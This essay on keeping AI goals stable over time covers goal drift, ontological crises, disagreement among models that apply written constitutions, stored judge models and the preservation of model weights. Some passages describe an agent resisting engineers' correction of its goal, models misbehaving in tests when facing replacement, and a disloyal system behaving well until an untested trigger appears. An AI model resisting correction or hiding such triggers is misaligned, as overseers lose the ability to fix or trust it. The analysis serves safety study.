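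An AI system's goals could change because they are mixed up with its habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, so that new experience alters both. They could also change because most goals refer to other concepts the system has, and those concepts may shift. The report calls this second possibility especially difficult to handle and says it is unclear what would happen to the goals if the concepts shifted.

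Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the case for preserving information solid. They are somewhat less certain that AI systems would stay motivated to follow that information, because they have no argument that identifies and excludes every source of drift. Even so, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, for example by resetting its systems to an earlier state, having some systems supervise others, and taking majority votes.

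Voting should work well against random drift, as LOCKSS polls do against random decay. But if all the systems learn from the same new data and their concepts shift in the same direction, they will all agree, and voting won't detect the shift.

Formation Research, by contrast, recommends restarts to stop a system from making its control permanent. It expects a restarted system's goals to return to an earlier configuration that no longer fits the world. Restoring the same bits could therefore keep a goal on course or leave it out of date, depending on what has changed in the meantime.

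### A goal file that says "maximise variable 7"

Suppose a company uses an AI system to manage a lake. The system's world-model, the part that predicts what will happen, turns readings from cameras and sensors into 20 numbered variables. The model formed these variables during training, so no engineer chose what they stand for. Tests show that variable 7 rises and falls with the number of fish. The company wants more fish, so an engineer writes a 19-byte goal file, "maximise variable 7", and stores 80 copies with checksums.

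A year later the company retrains the model from scratch on more data. Training starts from new random numbers, so nothing keeps a concept in its old position. The number of fish is now variable 12, and variable 7 tracks how cloudy the water is. The system then has to choose between two plans:

| Plan | Expected fish (old variable 7) | Expected cloudiness (new variable 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the spawning grounds | 900 | 10 |
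| Let fertiliser wash into the lake | 200 | 80 |

Before retraining, the system would have protected the spawning grounds, but now it lets in the fertiliser. All 80 copies of the goal file still match their checksums and one another. The software also worked correctly, since it read the file, looked up variable 7 and chose the plan with the higher value.

An engineer who notices can change the 7 to a 12. The repair is harder if the new model splits fish into two variables, one for native trout and one for introduced carp. The goal file doesn't include how many carp are worth one trout, because the old model had one variable for both. Health statisticians had the same problem when a revision of the disease codes split an old category.

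A designer can avoid bare numbers by putting a description in the goal. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed an agent that learns a model of its environment and then searches the model for whatever fits the description. His first example has three hidden true-or-false variables. The agent can normally observe two, and it scores a point whenever it sets one of its actions equal to "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned the model, exactly one variable fits. If the model had two unobserved variables, or none, the agent couldn't tell what its goal referred to.

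A description would still apply after the renumbering in the lake example, but the agent would still need a way to recognise fish. Hibbard assumes that the agent has a procedure for matching descriptions to its model but doesn't say how it works. He notes that the part of the model that matches a description may change as the agent learns. If nothing matches, the agent may fail, or keep learning in case a match appears later.

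The same article argues that, under some common assumptions, agents that can modify their own utility functions will choose not to. This is consistent with the point about matching, because an agent can leave every character of its utility function unchanged while the description in it comes to match something else.

Hibbard was fairly optimistic that designers could write descriptions flexible enough for the physical world. If the model eventually became accurate and stopped changing, the match would stop changing too. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), claims that in a similar simple example, an agent trained for long enough is almost certain to learn the true model. But in that example the agent's modelling language can express the environment's rules exactly, and nobody has a language that can do this for a lake.

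### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal is defined in terms of a world-model that it has replaced. The term comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which gives the example of an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them.

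Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what happens in the world. A reward signal only stands in for that, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it. He tries to translate the goal instead:

1. He describes each model as a finite set of states, with probabilities for how each action moves the agent between states and for what it observes in each one.
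2. He looks for a translation that assigns each new state to one or more old states, with probabilities, and for another in the opposite direction.
3. To test them, he translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the result back. It should agree with the new model's own prediction. He runs the same test in the other direction, and also compares what each model expects the agent to observe.
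4. A search program adjusts both translations to make the total disagreement as small as it can.
5. Each new state then gets the average score of the old states it translates to, weighted by their probabilities. If *U* is the old utility function and φ the translation from new to old, the new utility function is *U* ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then *U*".

The method ignores the names of the states and uses only how they behave, so it should handle simple renumbering, such as the variable for fish changing from 7 to 12.

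De Blanc tested his method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the method matched the two ends correctly, and matched the second and fourth new squares to the second and third old ones. It split the new middle square about equally between the second and third old squares. The right-hand end kept its score of 1 and every other square scored 0, as most people would expect.

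The translation looks less reliable with a different goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. No square in the longer corridor is both. De Blanc's translation gives the middle square a score of about 0.5 and the fourth a score of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if its designer wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left. She had no reason to specify which, since both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model.

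De Blanc presented his method as a beginning and called it ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computing for large ones. He left open how to handle new sensors, two models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous models. He also checked the result against his own intuition, which is easy to do for a corridor, but intuition may not help with trout and carp.

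The method also needs both models. If the lake company had overwritten the old model, the program could not translate the goal, even with 80 copies of the goal file. In OAIS terms, the old model is part of the goal's representation information, so the company needs to preserve it as carefully as the file.

### Would a separate values file be enough?

Forethought's report suggests that designers might be able to separate a system's goals cleanly from the rest of its thinking, perhaps as an explicit utility function, so that learning new facts would not change the goals. Finnveden has since said that preservation would then be straightforward, because an institution could store the values file with enough redundancy and error correction. He had mostly been imagining systems without such a clean separation.

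The lake system already has a separate values file. Retraining never changed that file, but the system still ended up pursuing a different goal. Keeping the file separate prevents learning from rewriting it, which removes one cause of drift, but learning can still change what the terms in the file refer to.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes a similar division in its formal model of what a person cares about. A fixed "reward object" specifies how much the person likes each feature of a situation, and an "ontology" specifies how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying the two for each feature and adding up the results gives the overall score.

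Suppose the reward object for the lake gives a weight of 3 to fish and 1 to clear water. Releasing carp would score 4 for fish and 5 for clear water, for a total of 17. Cleaning a stream would score 2 and 6, for a total of 12. If the ontology changes so that only native fish count, releasing carp might score 1 for fish, for a total of 8. The fish in the stream are all native, so cleaning it still scores 12, which is now the higher total. The weights, which are all that a values file of this kind would contain, haven't changed.

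*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise builds an agent's value system on top of a "grounding function", which measures how well things align with each value. In both schemes, the values file contains less information about what its terms mean when the values are more cleanly separated from their grounding.

The designers could store definitions with the file. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agent design, describes systems that keep an explicit set of concepts outside the individual agents. According to the survey, such a record can set out where a goal came from, who may change it and what counts as completing it, which helps a system detect unauthorised changes. But the definitions contain words that also need defining. An archive can stop adding definitions when it reaches terms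 its designated community already knows. An AI system has to interpret the remaining terms using what its trained model has learned, and retraining can change that.

Another option is to freeze the concepts. The lake system could keep its original fish detector while the rest of the model learned. The detector would still apply the old standard, but it would also have to classify things its makers never considered, such as a robotic fish, and it would return a number for them without an error message.

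Forethought's most extreme suggestion is to halt technological and social change so that no such cases arise. Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could be stable on Earth for millions of years because this would be compatible with complete stagnation. That confidence depends partly on keeping the interpreter's world the same, which no archive can do.

Or the agent could rewrite the file whenever its concepts change. In a footnote in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) mentions that an agent with a new ontology might change how it represents its goal to carry the goal over. In the lake example, replacing the 7 with a 12 preserves the goal but makes the file fail its checksum. If the copies were in a network like LOCKSS, the corrected copy would lose the next poll, and the system would restore the 7.

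Repeatedly rewriting the goal could also accumulate mistakes, as repeatedly converting a file does. An agent could avoid this as archives do, by translating from the original each time, if it also kept the original model. It would still need checksums to detect tampering with the original, and a record of who approved each translation.

### What an agent can do that an archive can't

Unlike a file, an AI agent may act to protect itself. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to improve themselves and make their goals explicit unless their designers counteracted this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk based on that paper, argued that they would also guard those goals, because a book-loving agent given the goal of burning books would spend its future working against what it now values. *Rational agents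 have universal drives* (2013) adds that systems will have a motive to store their data redundantly and with error detection.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of a long utility function if storing that part took more resources than it was worth, much as an archive short of money might discard a collection. It might also adopt a new goal to make a promise or threat believable. Their arguments concern idealised agents and imply that such agents would have a motive to preserve their goals, not that they would succeed.

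The motive would be most useful just before retraining. An agent that still reads variable 7 as fish may be able to predict that its retrained version will read it as cloudiness. That would be a disaster by its present standard, so it has a reason to correct the file or warn the engineers. Archivists get a similar opportunity when they test a converter while the original software still runs. But the agent has to foresee the change and have some say in its own training. It would have no chance to act if the engineers retrained it overnight and checked only the goal file.

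After retraining, the agent reads its goal as cloudy water, and the same motive gives it just as much reason to protect that goal. It may resist when the engineers try to change the 7 to a 12, because by its new reading the change would corrupt the goal.

An advanced agent might also interpret records far better than any archivist. The German archivists spent years working out missing code lists, while an agent could search every design note and test result from the lake project and quickly conclude that the company had meant fish. But if its goal is to maximise variable 7, knowing what the company meant gives it no reason to act on it.

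A goal written in words, such as "keep the lake healthy", leaves more room for good interpretation. The agent can check whether it is reading "healthy" correctly, but only against its current concept of health. If retraining has shifted that concept, the agent may check carefully and still find nothing wrong.

One remedy is to store reference outputs, as particle physicists do for their software. Before retraining, the company could save sensor recordings from a thousand situations, with the old system's score for each. The new system would then score the same recordings. A large difference between the two sets of scores would reveal the problem with variable 7 before the new system did anything to the lake. This check covers only the kinds of situation that somebody recorded, and the new system must be able to read data from the old sensors.

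A changed score may also be a correction. Perhaps the old variable 7 counted dead fish as well as living ones. Forethought raises the same difficulty about how to tell drift from a proper response to new information, and answers that it depends on the goal.

Outside users can help an archive decide, as the bomb disposal teams in Laos did when they checked the American coordinates on the ground. The lake system has no independent check. It measures success by variable 7, so cloudy water looks like a good result. An angler would notice that the fish were gone, and the company could act on the angler's complaint if it could still change the system.

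In Forethought's longest-lasting scenario, an institution has uncontested military and economic power. Outsiders might complain, but they couldn't make it change. It would have to rely on its own AI systems to notice mistakes, perhaps including stored minds restarted to act as judges. Outside users aren't a dependable safeguard either, since nearly 25 years passed before anyone found the errors in the bombing records.

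## Do different AI models read the same written rules in the same way?

The lake system is invented, but AI companies do write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own a model specification. Researchers have given rules like these to several models and asked each one whether the same conversation complied with them. This tests the interpreter directly, because every model receives the same text. Any disagreement must come from differences between the models or from ambiguity in the text, rather than from damage to the encoding.

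In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic proposed in 2022, a model compares two replies and picks the one that better follows a written rule. Developers then use those choices to train another model, so how the first model reads the rule affects how the second behaves.

### Five models and 56 rules

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and tested how five openly available models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3) applied them. They gave each model real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether the AI's reply complied with one rule. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling didn't cause the differences between their answers.

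For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The panel split in 94% of conversations on a rule that replies must recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and in 86% on a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". It split in 24% even on a rule about opposing torture and slavery, which was one of the least disputed.

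Counting dissent treats a 4–1 vote the same as a 3–2 vote. The researchers therefore also measured Shannon entropy, a quantity from the same theory that underlies error-correcting codes. If *p* is the share of votes for an answer, the entropy is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over all the answers:

- A 5–0 vote gives 0 bits.
- A 4–1 vote gives 0.26 for the majority (0.8 × 0.32) plus 0.46 for the minority (0.2 × 2.32), or 0.72 bits.
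- A 3–2 vote gives 0.44 plus 0.53, or 0.97 bits.

The equality rule averaged 0.81 bits, about the same as five coin tosses, which would average 0.83 bits and give a mixed result 94% of the time.

The models may still have been applying the rule consistently. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a recipe, a model that expects every reply to affirm equal rights will fail the answer, while a model that thinks the rule doesn't apply will pass it. A single yes-or-no question combines two judgements, whether a principle applies and, if it does, which reply it favours. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) measures agreement on each separately.

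Forcing models to choose may also exaggerate how much they disagree. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Each model gave one of these two answers between 48% and 100% of the time. Some of the dissenting votes on Anthropic's rules may come from models that would have picked neither side if allowed.

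### Prescribing a method of interpretation

Courts have long had to apply vague laws, and lawyers have developed conventions for interpreting them. He and colleagues turned 12 of these conventions into instructions for the models. One instruction was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at the rule's purpose, and another was to do whatever best served that purpose. A third, "negative implication", was to treat anything missing from a list as deliberately left out.

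The researchers tried each instruction on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy in bits.

| What the reply must do | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
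| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best instruction reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, but which instruction worked best depended on the rule. Negative implication worked best for the rules on equality and human control but made no difference for the rule on caution. Someone writing a new rule wouldn't know in advance which instruction to choose.

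The instructions also need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's point that such conventions are themselves general rules and cannot "provide for their own interpretation". In OAIS, representation information likewise needs further representation information. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends supplementing the principles with human decisions on particular cases, taken from many contexts and cultures.

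### Is the text or the reader responsible?

He and colleagues also gave all 12 instructions to a single model, Qwen2.5, to see how much its answers depended on the method. Its answers varied least on the equality rule, which had divided the five models most, with only about 0.03 bits of disagreement. The rules on torture and freedom of thought, which had divided the models least, were among the five rules on which its answers varied most.

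For the equality rule, changing the model mattered far more than changing the method. The rule was ambiguous because it didn't say whether it applied to recipes, but this became visible only when it was tested on a different model. Someone who had tested it only on Qwen2.5 would have thought it was clear.

The researchers then trained a smaller model to reword the five rules on which Qwen2.5 had varied most. They rewarded it when Qwen2.5's 12 readings agreed and penalised it for large edits. The best rewrites reduced average entropy from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits.

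In one case, a requirement to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery was changed to not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. A reply containing only a recipe plainly satisfies the new rule. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrite saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule is weaker. A model that changes the subject when a user defends slavery arguably breaks the old rule but satisfies the new one.

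A simpler method, which prompted the smaller model without training it, replaced a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity with one requiring every reply to include an original "song or rhyme" that promoted good behaviour. Readers can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, so a low disagreement score is weak evidence that the rule still means what its author intended.

The rewriting experiment used one model with 12 methods, so it doesn't show that the five models would agree on the new wordings. It also left out the equality rule.

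### Three evaluators and one specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that OpenAI's specification handles badly. They paired values at random from a list of more than 3,000 and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured how much the twelve disagreed.

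Three leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then each read the complete specification and judged 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models. Claude flagged 48% of them as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 and Gemini each flagged about 36%. Pairs of evaluators agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the replies.

Pairs of evaluators agreed 72% of the time on average, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The evaluators flagged 40% of replies overall, and two evaluators flagging replies at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The real evaluators' agreement was 20 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 48, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Statisticians usually call that moderate.

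Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply provided one, and o3 passed it because it contained nothing false. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories conflicted with the requirement to be factual. In another case, o3 was the stricter evaluator. It failed a reply explaining how banks assess loans because the reply had no disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude passed it.

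The researchers also counted how often the replies of all five OpenAI models broke the specification. The rate was 1.1% in a random sample of requests, but 5.1% in requests on which those models had disagreed strongly. It rose from 0.7% for the requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% for those with the most.

Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the specification. If five very different replies all break it, perhaps no reply could satisfy it. They found conflicts that fit this explanation, such as one principle that required models to assume good intentions when a safety principle required them to withhold information. But the evaluators also read the specification differently, so the rate depends on how their judgments are combined. The 9.7% comes from a majority vote, and it rises to 49.4% if one evaluator's objection is enough to fail a reply. The requests were written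 to be difficult, so neither figure applies to everyday use.

### Longer definitions and newer models

More detailed text may remove much of this disagreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compares short definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer ones. Its long definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with exceptions and worked examples. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 24 of every 1,000 WildChat conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition, and in one in 1,000 when they used the long one. The largest improvement was 57-fold, for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

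This is good evidence that vague wording causes much of the trouble, although both researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Most WildChat conversations are harmless and easy to classify, which keeps the rates low. On a harder set of requests, three leading models reading the long definition of non-violent crime were still not unanimous in 84 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 301 for three people reading the same document.

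More detail didn't help every model equally. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest version, still disagreed with Opus on harassment intent about six times per 1,000. When the two differed, Nano usually flagged too much, because it reacted to harmful words and missed the exceptions that followed. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements among the largest models and found that most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different but real provision of the document.

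The long definitions are also tailored to the models used to revise them. The researchers ran several current models on each draft, found where the models disagreed, and added a ruling to settle each disagreement. They tested the results on separate conversations, but not on a later generation of models, which might have trouble with passages that every model in 2026 interprets the same way.

Adding text can also change how a model reads what was already there. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six recent models a simplified version of OpenAI's specification with 57 rules. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none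 when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. One of the rules read more leniently was that models should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. That reading may be right, since lawyers also interpret each provision in light of the rest, but nobody had written down that the other rules should weaken this one.

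Liao and colleagues also compared each model's verdict on the whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its judgements on each rule. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that increase is expected. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of conversations under each rule, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false flag in about 44% of conversations. Training one model to make its verdicts match reduced its rate of conflict from 71% to 38%.

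### Successive versions of the same model

These experiments compare models that were available at about the same time, whereas many successive models would interpret a goal stored for centuries. The five-model panel included two pairs of successive versions, Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, but the disagreement figures pool all five votes, so they don't show how often a model disagreed with its predecessor. GPT-5.4, Mini and Nano are different sizes of one generation, so comparing them doesn't show this either.

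Successive versions from one company might agree more than rival models do, because the company can reuse data and methods. But over longer periods, versions could differ much more than today's models do. Today's models have learned from much of the same writing, and none has had to replace its whole picture of the world, as an agent does in an ontological crisis.

How a model applies a rule can also depend on what it treats as settled fact, which Zhang and colleagues point out can change over time. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently because of the requirement to be accurate. A model trained fifty years from now could apply the same requirement, word for word, and refuse different essays.

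## Would storing the interpreter along with the goal keep its meaning?

Later models may interpret a rule differently, so an institution could keep the model that first interpreted it. Forethought similarly suggests storing the goal as one or more minds that can consider the details of a case and reach a decision. These could be emulations of human brains, if anyone learns to make them, or an AI system designed to interpret a rule such as "preserve democracy".

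### A fresh judge for every hard case

The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The institution saves a copy of the judge, with its original values.
2. Ordinary AI systems make the routine decisions, trying to do what the judge would recommend.
3. When a case is unclear or the stakes are high, the institution starts several new copies of the judge from the saved version.
4. It gives each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order.
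5. Some copies advise on how to brief the others. Then they all compare their verdicts and discuss any differences.
6. If a particular argument or piece of information keeps dividing them, the institution chooses an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. It may also build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome material and keep it away from the judges.

A fresh copy of the judge has less opportunity to drift than one that has worked for a thousand years, because it learns only what it needs for one case.

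Forethought thinks, more speculatively, that an institution with a complicated goal would want a central source of interpretation like this. The other AI systems would only have to follow its rulings, which supervisors could check more easily than whether each system shared a long list of values. Central rulings would also stop distant branches from developing slightly different values and coming into conflict. But one faulty judge could mislead everybody, so the institution might keep several judges and settle their disagreements before anyone acted.

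### The briefing problem

Storing the interpreter along with the goal resembles emulation, in which an archive runs the original program on an imitation of its old computer. Both keep the original interpreter, so nobody has to translate the old text into new terms. Both also need a working machine to run on, which someone has to maintain or replace.

But when van der Knijff ran Quattro Pro in an emulator, he gave it spreadsheets from 1996. The judge would mostly get cases that nobody had foreseen when the institution saved it. That is more like opening a 2025 file in Quattro Pro. Somebody has to convert the file first, and the result depends partly on the conversion.

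In OAIS terms, the judge is a designated community whose knowledge base never changes. Archives normally explain old material to new readers, but here someone has to explain to the judge how the world has changed. Forethought concedes that this could cause drift, because the judge might have to learn many facts. Even if the world had changed little, there could be several reasonable ways to summarize a complicated case, and the choice of summary could change the verdict.

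Suppose the lake company stores a judge in 2030 to decide what counts as a healthy lake. By 2230 the water is too warm for the native trout, and engineers want to replace them with a genetically altered fish. They could describe the plan in two ways:

- It would replace the last native trout with an artificial fish that has never lived in the wild.
- It would save the trout's descendants by giving them the one trait they need to survive.

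Both descriptions could be accurate, but the judge might reject the plan after reading one and approve it after reading the other. If it asked for all the data instead, it would need to learn two centuries of genetics and ecology from textbooks that someone would have to choose.

Giving several copies different summaries would help reveal this problem. If their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, and the judges themselves agreed that the order shouldn't matter, the institution would know something was wrong. Forethought says that comparing copies might not remove all the arbitrariness but could greatly reduce it.

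Extra copies of the interpreter help more if their briefings are independent, just as extra copies of a file help more if they fail independently. Suppose five copies each get a separately written briefing, and each briefing has a 10% chance of leading to the wrong verdict. A majority vote would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. If all five briefings instead draw on the same records, and those records mislead every copy in 5% of cases, the vote would be wrong about 5.8% of the time, assuming the copies still err independently at the 10% rate in the other cases. Adding more copies could not bring that below 5%.

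The judge is there to catch drift in the institution's working AI systems, but those same systems would probably collect the records and write the first briefings. They could influence the judge without lying, by leaving out a fact they no longer treated as important.

### Updating the judge

The institution could instead teach the judge about the new world and keep the updated version. The judge would then need less explanation for each case, but every lesson might change its values.

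Forethought proposes several precautions for AI systems that have to learn. For each new skill or fact, the institution could look for the smallest change that would teach it to a trusted system. It could then test the changed system in simulated crises and have less-informed copies question it. Tools for inspecting the system's internal calculations could also help. A supervisor might watch for signs that the system's goals had changed but not read the argument that changed them, to avoid being persuaded by it.

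Some situations are hard to simulate, such as events that unfold over many years. Others are easy to recognise but hard to fake. For example, nobody may be able to find the factors of a certain very large number, but any computer could check them by multiplying. A disloyal system could behave well until someone showed it those factors. Forethought proposes supervising a system whenever it meets an input that nobody could have tested, and using the inspection tools as well. It thinks an institution willing to pay for those tools could, more likely than not, make them good enough.

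These precautions seem most useful against sudden changes and deliberate deception. Gradual, well-meant changes are harder to judge. Forethought suggests looking for an accurate summary of what the updated system wants that would convince a less-informed copy that the updated system had broken a rule. But if someone told a physician from 1800, accurately, that modern surgeons cut open patients' chests and stop their hearts, he might well conclude that surgeons had abandoned the duty to do no harm. He would need to learn about anaesthetics and heart-lung machines to judge fairly. An old copy of the judge would need the same kind of education to assess its updated version, so updating the judge doesn't avoid the briefing problem.

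Updating would probably still work well for some goals. A judge could misunderstand many small things and still recognise an egregious use of weapons of mass destruction. Updating would be much less reliable for a goal such as a healthy lake, where much of the disagreement is about what the words should cover.

### Stopping the world from changing

An institution that trusted neither the briefings nor the updates could try to prevent new cases. It could refuse to investigate new philosophical ideas and, if it were powerful enough, stop everyone else from investigating them. Forethought points out that even incoherent values might then remain stable, because nobody would discover the incoherence. The institution could also halt technological progress, so that the judges faced only dilemmas they had already considered.

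Stagnation would harm everyone living under it, and it could leave a civilisation unable to escape Earth before the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable. It also wouldn't stop nature from changing. The lake could fill with silt, and over a million years its fish would evolve. Forethought expects that philosophical ideas are more likely than new technology to cause drift, so an institution might restrict only the ideas. But it would still have to explain each new invention to its judges.

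Restarting minds over and over may also be wrong. Forethought says that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that some AI systems might deserve moral consideration too. It doesn't try to settle whether resets are wrong, partly because an unscrupulous institution might use them anyway.

### What Anthropic has promised to keep

Nobody can build such an institution yet, but Anthropic has begun to preserve old models. According to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, it announced the policy on 4 November 2025. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

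When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. Anthropic will keep the transcripts with the weights, but did not commit to acting on the preferences. Its reasons were the interests of users and researchers, the possible welfare of the models, and safety, because some models had misbehaved in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic did not propose using old models to judge what newer ones should do.

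In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic later added an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also said it would try to preserve them if the company closed.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't mean people can use it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, as retired a year later, and requests to retired models fail. The company hopes to make its past models public again, but the cost of running them rises roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users could still talk to the model after the company retired it on 5 January 2026, and developers could ask for access, but the company did not commit to doing the same for every model.

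Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. When a company publishes a model's weights, as with Llama and Qwen, anyone who downloads them can keep a copy whatever the company decides. This gives popular open models some of the protection that LOCKSS gives journals, although nobody has to check or keep the copies.

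Some models may be too dangerous to keep. The essay *Model weight preservation* quotes an example from Haggstrom, in which a company discovers that a model it has released can help people build biological weapons. If the company shut the model down but kept the weights, someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. An institution that stored its goal as a capable mind in many places would face the same risk at every site.

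### What a model needs besides its weights

A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers. To produce text, other software first splits the user's words into numbered pieces called tokens. It then uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights don't contain everything needed for this:

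| Component | What it does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered tokens and back | The same number may stand for a different word |
| Chat template | Adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's | An extra marker can change the answer |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the conversation | Different instructions can produce different behaviour |
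| Inference engine | Runs the calculations | Engines have different default settings and ways of rounding |
| Decoding settings | Determine how the software chooses each token | A penalty for repeating words may spoil a calculation |
| Processor | Does the arithmetic | It may add the same numbers in a different order |

These components are part of the model's representation information. Anthropic's commitment mentions only the weights and the records of each model's use. The company also says it is preserving the ability to make past models available again, which would require the other components.

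The saved weights also lack anything the model learned during a conversation. *Model weight preservation* explains that current models hold such information in temporary calculations or in separate memory. A judge that spent a week learning about the lake would lose all of that knowledge when the institution restarted it from its weights. Losing it is the purpose of using a fresh judge, but somebody then has to brief the judge again.

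### Do identical weights give identical answers?

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five openly available models on five inference engines and compared the results with those from a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and processor the same, and set the software always to choose the most probable token. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, answered 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with the reference program but only 61.9% with the engine Ollama. More than a quarter of its answers differed between the two.

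Much of this gap came from two settings that a user could easily miss. Ollama inserted an extra token at the start of the prompt, even when told to leave the prompt alone, and it penalised repetition by default. Removing the token raised the model's score by about 7 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by about 12. Llama 3.1 8B also scored about 10 points lower with Ollama than with the reference program, and removing the token raised its score by about 8. The three Qwen3 models were much less sensitive, with each one's scores on the same problems varying by less than half a point across all the engines.

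For a stored judge, a safety test may be more relevant than a mathematics test. Pape and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model prompts designed to make it break its rules, and its vulnerability varied by 8.9 percentage points depending on the engine. An institution could therefore keep every weight intact, restart the judge on a different engine, and find it easier to manipulate.

Even with the same engine and settings, the answers may differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model's calculations contain a great many additions, and the software may change their order to save time.

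Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times. The software always chose the most probable token, but the model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

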